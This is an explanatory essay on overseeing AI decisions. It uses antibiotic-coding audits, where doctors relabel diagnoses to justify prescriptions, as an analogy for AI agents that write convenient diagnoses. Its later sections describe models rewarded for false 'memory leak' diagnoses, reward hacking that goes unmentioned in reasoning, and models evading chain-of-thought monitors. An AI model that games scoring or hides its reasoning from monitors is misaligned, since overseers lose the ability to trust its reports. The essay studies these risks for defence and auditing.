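Catching an error is only useful if the system then does something better. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen and colleagues (not the team that tested the AI overseers) took 150 cases in which a medical AI system had made its first serious error. They restarted each case from the same point several times, changing only the feedback. The system received no comment, only an instruction to reconsider because its decision had not been accepted, or a correction that described the problem, the right action and the clinical reason for it. Clinicians then rated the system's next two decisions without knowing which feedback it had received.

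| Result | Bare rejection | Correction with clinical content |
|---|---|---|
| The original error was gone at the next decision | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| The next decision was also defensible and had no potential for serious harm | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| A new, unrelated risk of harm appeared within two decisions | 19.7% | 30.2% |

A bare rejection signaled that something was wrong, but the system usually failed to work out what, so an Approve button and a Deny button give an overseer very little influence over what happens next. Writing the same correction as ordinary prose worked about as well as a structured form (72.6 percent), so the effect came from the correction's content rather than its format.

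The increase in new risks is harder to explain. The 10.5-point difference is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 19. Clinicians found few corrections that were dangerous in themselves. The researchers suspect that the system kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it outdated. Claims that the latest evidence didn't support made up 21 percent of the new problems after a correction and 13 percent after a bare rejection, which fits that explanation but doesn't account for most of the new problems. Only 39.6 percent of corrected cases had the error fixed, a defensible decision and no new serious risk within two decisions.

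An overseer can guard against outdated corrections by attaching a condition to each one, such as "withhold the blood thinner until tonight's scan, then decide again". The system should treat the correction as another dated entry in the case file and reconsider it whenever new evidence arrives.

The experiment's corrections named the right action as well as the problem, so the results don't show what correcting the diagnosis alone would achieve in a system that states it separately. The researchers also prepared the corrections carefully, so the results may not carry over to a tired reviewer who writes vague or wrong ones.

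### What the law asks a reviewer to be able to check

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device and is therefore regulated more lightly. Among other conditions, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it to diagnose or treat a patient. The Act doesn't require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes.

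The European Union's AI Act relies more on the reviewer. It requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the person overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain what the law means for hospitals, where most clinical AI tools count as high-risk. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs, monitor its operation and, if a patient asks, explain what part the system played in a decision and what mainly drove its output. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In an EU survey, only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready.

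Dennstädt and colleagues write that the duties for high-risk systems become enforceable in August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so a hospital needs to confirm which date applies to its own systems. An agent that restarts an ordinary web server would usually fall outside both laws.

Neither law requires a system to state a diagnosis before it chooses a remedy. A diagnosis with quoted evidence is still a practical way to give reviewers something to check, and their authority to override the system is more meaningful if editing the diagnosis changes the remedy. But if the system fails the intervention test, even a physician's thorough review of the diagnosis does not examine the basis for the recommendation.

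## When the diagnosis is written to fit the remedy

A doctor or an AI system can also choose a remedy first and then find a diagnosis that justifies it. An overseer who compares the two will see a good match. The best evidence that this happens comes from clinics that audit antibiotic prescriptions by diagnosis.

### Turning bronchitis into sinusitis

Acute bronchitis is nearly always viral, so antibiotics rarely help, whereas sinusitis is sometimes bacterial. A clinic that wants fewer needless prescriptions can count how often each doctor gives antibiotics for bronchitis and send the doctor the result. The doctor can then lower the figure by prescribing fewer antibiotics, or by prescribing them as before and recording the diagnosis as sinusitis instead.

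Suppose a doctor sees 200 patients with bronchitis and gives antibiotics to 100 of them, so the audited rate is 50 percent. The same doctor sees 100 patients with sinusitis and gives antibiotics to 80. Once the audit begins, the doctor treats everyone as before but records 60 of the treated bronchitis visits as sinusitis. That leaves 140 bronchitis visits, 40 of them treated, and the audited rate falls to 29 percent. The last column of the table shows a doctor who reaches the same rate by giving antibiotics to 42 fewer bronchitis patients.

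| | Before the audit | 60 treated visits relabelled | 42 prescriptions dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis: treated / all | 100 / 200 | 40 / 140 | 58 / 200 |
| Audited rate | 50% | 29% | 29% |
| Sinusitis: treated / all | 80 / 100 | 140 / 160 | 80 / 100 |
| Rate across both diagnoses | 60% | 60% | 46% |

The audited rate doesn't distinguish the last two columns, but the bottom row does, because moving a visit from one diagnosis to the other changes neither the number of prescriptions nor the number of visits.

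*Diagnostic shifting* means choosing a diagnosis because it justifies an action already preferred or because it avoids an audit. It can happen without an outright lie. A patient with a cough, a blocked nose and a sore face could reasonably get more than one diagnosis, and a doctor who has already decided on antibiotics can choose the one that justifies them.

An intervention test can miss this. If someone changed "sinusitis" back to "bronchitis" on one of the 60 charts, a doctor who follows the prescribing rules would withdraw the antibiotic. The diagnosis would then appear to determine the remedy, even though the doctor had chosen "sinusitis" in order to prescribe the antibiotic.

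### What clinics found when they looked

*Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing* (Percival, Dukes and colleagues, 2026) studied seven walk-in clinics in Iowa. From November 2021, clinicians could see how often they prescribed antibiotics for "never-events", and how they compared with colleagues. Never-events were 555 respiratory and ear diagnoses that antibiotics do not help. Supervisors discussed the results in performance reviews. A visit was left out of the count if any of its recorded diagnoses might justify an antibiotic, so a clinician could exclude a bronchitis visit by adding "sinusitis" to the chart.

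Never-events fell from 11.8 to 8.3 percent of all visits, while the share of visits ending in an antibiotic rose from 23.1 to 23.7 percent. After adjusting for the pandemic, the season and differences between patients, the researchers estimated that prescribing dropped by 8 percent at first and then rose by about 1 percent a month. At that pace, the drop would have disappeared in about nine months. The researchers interviewed ten clinicians, some of whom admitted to changing their codes. One said, "I've only changed how I play the computer game," and reported treating patients just as before.

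The interviews are stronger evidence of shifting than the coding figures. Before the feedback began, about 12 of every 1,000 visits had both a never-event diagnosis and an antibiotic. If clinicians had relabelled all 12, never-events would have fallen from 118 to 106 per 1,000 visits, but they fell to 83. Most of the drop must therefore have come from visits without an antibiotic, and relabelling those makes a clinician's score worse. The pandemic may have changed which illnesses people came in with. Some clinicians may also have learned to code more accurately, since the interviews revealed confusion between two kinds of middle-ear inflammation. The study had no control group that could separate these explanations.

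Madaras-Kelly (2020), in *Impact of Implementation of the Core Elements of Outpatient Antibiotic Stewardship*, also reported that diagnostic coding changed as antibiotic prescribing fell at US veterans' clinics. *Unintended consequences of a quality measure for acute bronchitis* warns that measures covering a narrow set of diagnoses can cause shifts in diagnosis, and advises checking related conditions that the measure leaves out.

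Other researchers looked for shifting and found none. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, piloted the trial of written justifications with 28 clinicians at one Chicago practice. Diagnoses that do not warrant antibiotics became slightly more common during the pilot, whereas shifting would have made them less common. Harrigan, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses*, followed 29 primary care practices before, during and after a programme of monthly feedback, and saw a similar change.

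The table compares the periods before and during feedback. Percival's team counted all visits and the other two counted only respiratory visits, so only the direction of each change is comparable.

| Study | Visits whose diagnoses rarely or never justify antibiotics | Visits ending in an antibiotic, all diagnoses together |
|---|---|---|
| Percival and colleagues | 11.8% → 8.3% | 23.1% → 23.7% |
| Persell and colleagues | 26.0% → 28.7% | 38.7% → 24.2% |
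| Harrigan and colleagues | 71.3% → 76.2% | 35.2% → 23.0% |

In the practices that Harrigan's team followed, sinusitis fell from 18.4 to 12.8 percent of respiratory visits during the feedback, then rose to 16.2 percent after it ended. Doctors who were using sinusitis diagnoses to hide prescriptions would have recorded more of them during the feedback. Doctors may choose a diagnosis to fit the prescription even when they aren't hiding anything, because a doctor who prescribes fewer antibiotics needs fewer diagnoses that justify them. The three periods also covered different months, so some of the change may reflect which infections were circulating.

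A fourth study, *Improving antimicrobial prescribing for upper respiratory infections in the emergency department* (Jones, Fabre and colleagues, 2021), found no significant trend in diagnoses of bronchitis, pharyngitis or sinusitis, but it describes running this check at the control hospitals, where doctors received no feedback and had no reason to shift their diagnoses. Its figures for all respiratory diagnoses together are more convincing. Prescribing fell from 35.9 to 30.6 percent in the emergency departments with feedback and rose from 38.1 to 40.6 percent in those without it.

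Percival and colleagues suspect that shifting occurred in Iowa because of how the clinics introduced the measure. Only about 35 percent of clinicians attended the initial teaching session, and supervisors used the scores in reviews. The Chicago clinicians were volunteers who received up to $300 a month for taking part, regardless of what they prescribed. Shifting may be most likely where a score affects someone's standing at work and another label is easy to find, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

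### High prescribers and favourable labels

Doctors who prescribe more antibiotics also tend to record diagnoses that justify them, a pattern that *Implementing with intention* (Castillo, Frost and colleagues, 2025) calls coding bias. JournalFeed's *Coding Bias for "Sinusitis" to Justify Antibiotic Prescribing* summarises a 2019 study of a telemedicine service that assigned patients to physicians at random, so each physician should have seen much the same mix of infections. But the quarter of physicians who prescribed the most antibiotics labelled colds as sinusitis far more often than the low prescribers did.

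Random assignment makes sicker patients an unlikely explanation, but doctors may still honestly disagree about the diagnosis. A doctor who sincerely believes that many colds are bacterial sinusitis reaches and records that diagnosis before choosing a treatment. If the doctor is wrong, the problem is diagnostic skill, which an audit of coding habits won't fix.

Treatment can influence the recorded diagnosis even without an antibiotic audit. *Antibiotic Use in a Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Practicing Integrative Medicine* compared newborns with infections who did and did not receive antibiotics. Clinicians had coded 55.1 percent of the treated group as neonatal sepsis and 67.1 percent of the untreated group under a vaguer code for newborn infections. The researchers think the treatment probably influenced the code. If so, anyone who later used the codes to judge whether the antibiotics were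 necessary would be relying on evidence that the prescriptions had influenced.

### Counting remedies across all diagnoses

In 2022 the National Committee for Quality Assurance, a US body that sets measures for health insurers, introduced a pooled measure called AXR. It is the percentage of outpatient visits for respiratory conditions that lead to an antibiotic within three days, whether the doctor records pneumonia, sinusitis, bronchitis or another respiratory diagnosis. Castillo and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to change the recorded diagnosis, as the bottom row of the bronchitis table illustrates.

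The drawback of a pooled measure is that nobody can say what the right prescribing rate is. The target for bronchitis alone is close to zero, but a clinic that gave no antibiotics for any respiratory condition would be failing its patients with pneumonia. The right rate also rises during an outbreak of strep throat and falls during a viral pandemic. A pooled measure is most useful for comparing a doctor with colleagues who see similar patients, or with the doctor's own past rate. Castillo and colleagues recommend reporting it beside measures for single conditions, which give doctors something specific to change.

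A doctor could still remove a visit from AXR's count by recording, say, a skin infection, because AXR excludes patients who have a non-respiratory reason for an antibiotic. Counting antibiotics across all visits, as the Iowa study did, prevents this.

The same choice arises with software. If a company audits only the restarts that its agent files under "cause unknown", the agent's developers have a reason to prefer a version that writes "memory leak" instead. If the company counts all restarts per 100 alerts, the wording of the diagnosis doesn't affect the count.

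### How training could reward a convenient diagnosis

Training can shift a model's diagnoses even if the model doesn't understand audits, because it makes whatever earned a high score more likely. Suppose developers train the prod-api agent on outages and give it one point if the alert clears within the hour and another if a reviewer approves the diagnosis and remedy. The reviewer judges whether the two sound plausible together but does not open the case file. The table gives invented probabilities for a case in which the oversized import is the true cause.

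| Diagnosis and remedy | Alert clears | Reviewer approves | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Import too big", restart | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| "Import too big", larger server | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| "Memory leak", restart | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Training would favour the last row, a false diagnosis attached to a stopgap, although nobody meant to reward either. If the reviewer checked the case file and approved "memory leak" only 30 percent of the time, that row's score would fall to 1.2, and the true diagnosis with the larger server would score highest. The developers should therefore, where possible, reward diagnoses that someone has verified rather than those that sound right.

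Google has observed a related effect in free-form reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's visible reasoning as well as its answers. The researchers looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with hacking fell by 61 percent. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, mentions stayed roughly constant. The run was not part of any released model, but it is good evidence that grading stated reasons can change what a model writes without improving its behavior.

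A smaller amount of such pressure may do little. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this pressure would cause damage, and it aims to avoid it.

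Leaving the diagnosis ungraded protects it only partly. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed rewards as one cause of less informative reasoning. It also cites earlier work on another cause, which is that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so grading the answer can affect the reasoning too.

These findings all concern free-form reasoning. The claim that a model rewarded for approved diagnoses would learn to shift them is an inference, supported by these results and by the behaviour of some clinicians. A developer could test it by training two copies of a model on the same outages, rewarding one for approved diagnoses and the other for verified causes. The inference would be much stronger if the first copy diagnosed memory leaks more often than the second on new outages, especially when it chose to restart.

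Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its own output. Monitoring improved in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The method needs no labels and no monitor to train against, which avoids one of the pressures described above. But a shifted diagnosis can carry a lot of information about the output. If "memory leak" always comes before a restart, an engineer who reads it can predict the restart even when the server has no memory leak. A builder who uses this training therefore has to check separately that the diagnosis fits the case file.

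### Answers without written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, an overseer has some chance of seeing that it chose the remedy before the diagnosis. For example, the model might propose a restart and only then look for a cause that would justify it. The chance of seeing this is shrinking because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down the steps.

The outlook was better a year ago. *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that the reasoning of frontier models was generally, though not perfectly, good enough for monitors to detect misbehaviour, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last.

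In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected more evidence of the link with text prediction and urged all frontier labs to publish the relationship for their own models.

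The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar trends in December. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than expected. AISI also found that recent models can evade monitors more often than earlier ones could.

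A model that can settle an answer silently may not do so, and a competition problem is unlike an outage. Still, choosing between a restart and a larger server probably takes less work than a strong student does in 40 minutes. A builder can therefore no longer assume that the diagnosis came before the remedy just because it appears first in the record.

Hiding the case file from the step that chooses the remedy doesn't fully solve this, because the first step can still write whichever diagnosis will lead to a restart. An overseer who checks the diagnosis itself is less affected as models' reasoning becomes less visible. The server logs show whether an import started at 1:30, however the model arrived at its claim.

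### Checks an auditor can run

The easiest check is to compare the mix of diagnoses before and after auditing begins. In the bronchitis example, sinusitis rises from 33 to 53 percent of the 300 visits, far more than chance would produce. But a doctor who relabelled only 15 visits would cut the audited rate from 50 to 46 percent while raising the share of sinusitis by 5 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance with 300 visits. The auditor should compare the same months of the year and include an unaudited group, so that an outbreak of sinusitis isn't mistaken for misconduct.

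Comparing one doctor's mix of diagnoses with another's is less reliable, because doctors code differently. *Variable Use of Diagnostic Codes for Acute Respiratory Infections* (Livorsi, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examined 6 million visits to US veterans' hospitals and clinics and found that differences between individual clinicians explained about 41 percent of the variation in whether a visit received a respiratory infection code at all. A doctor's own past is a better baseline, but it hides any shifting that was already a habit before the audit, and it can't distinguish shifting from an honest improvement in coding.

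An AI system is easier to audit for this because it can diagnose the same cases twice. For example, the auditor can run 500 past outages through the versions from before and after auditing began, or through one version with and without a notice that someone will review the diagnosis. Because the faults are the same in both runs, any change in the mix of diagnoses must come from the system or from chance variation. The comparison will miss a convenient diagnosis that the system gives in both runs.

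Tracking the total number of remedies across all diagnoses also takes little effort, and relabelling can't distort the total as long as it includes every case. That condition matters in medicine because many records give no reason for a prescription. University of Michigan's *Better medical record-keeping needed to fight antibiotic overuse, studies suggest* reports that about 35 percent of adults who received an antibiotic at an office visit had no specific reason for it on record. A measure restricted to certain diagnoses, even a broad one like AXR, may miss those prescriptions.

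A steady total can hide changes that cancel out, such as fewer antibiotics for bronchitis and more for ear infections that didn't need them. A yes-or-no count also misses a switch to a worse drug or a longer course. And a total that stays at 60 percent doesn't show the auditor which patients should have gone without antibiotics.

A blind second diagnosis is the most direct check, but it takes the most work. The auditor gives a second reviewer the case file with the first diagnosis and the remedy removed, asks for a diagnosis, and compares the two. Some disagreement is normal, so the auditor should check whether the first diagnoses tend to be ones that justify the remedy. Suppose the reviewer sees bronchitis in 60 of the 140 treated sinusitis visits but in only 2 of the 20 untreated ones. Ordinary mistakes would probably affect both groups about equally, so the gap suggests that the decision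 to treat influenced the label.

The second reviewer can do little with a case that could support either diagnosis, and the diagnosis is easiest to shift in those cases. *Antibiotic misuse in respiratory tract infections in children and adults*, a multi-hospital study, used a panel to establish the diagnoses. The panel could not reach a conclusion for 88 patients, 98 percent of whom were receiving antibiotics. The study left these patients out of its analysis, and an auditor who did the same would lose some of the most useful cases.

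The reviewer also depends on a case file that someone else may have shaped to fit a remedy. A doctor who has decided on antibiotics may write down the sore face and leave out the clear lungs, and an agent inclined to restart prod-api may retrieve the memory graph and never open the import log. Removing the remedy from the file does not restore the missing evidence. For an AI system, the auditor should let the reviewer query the monitoring data directly, but only up to the moment of the first diagnosis, so that the reviewer does not see the restart. The reviewer should also be a person or a different model from the one that made the first diagnosis.
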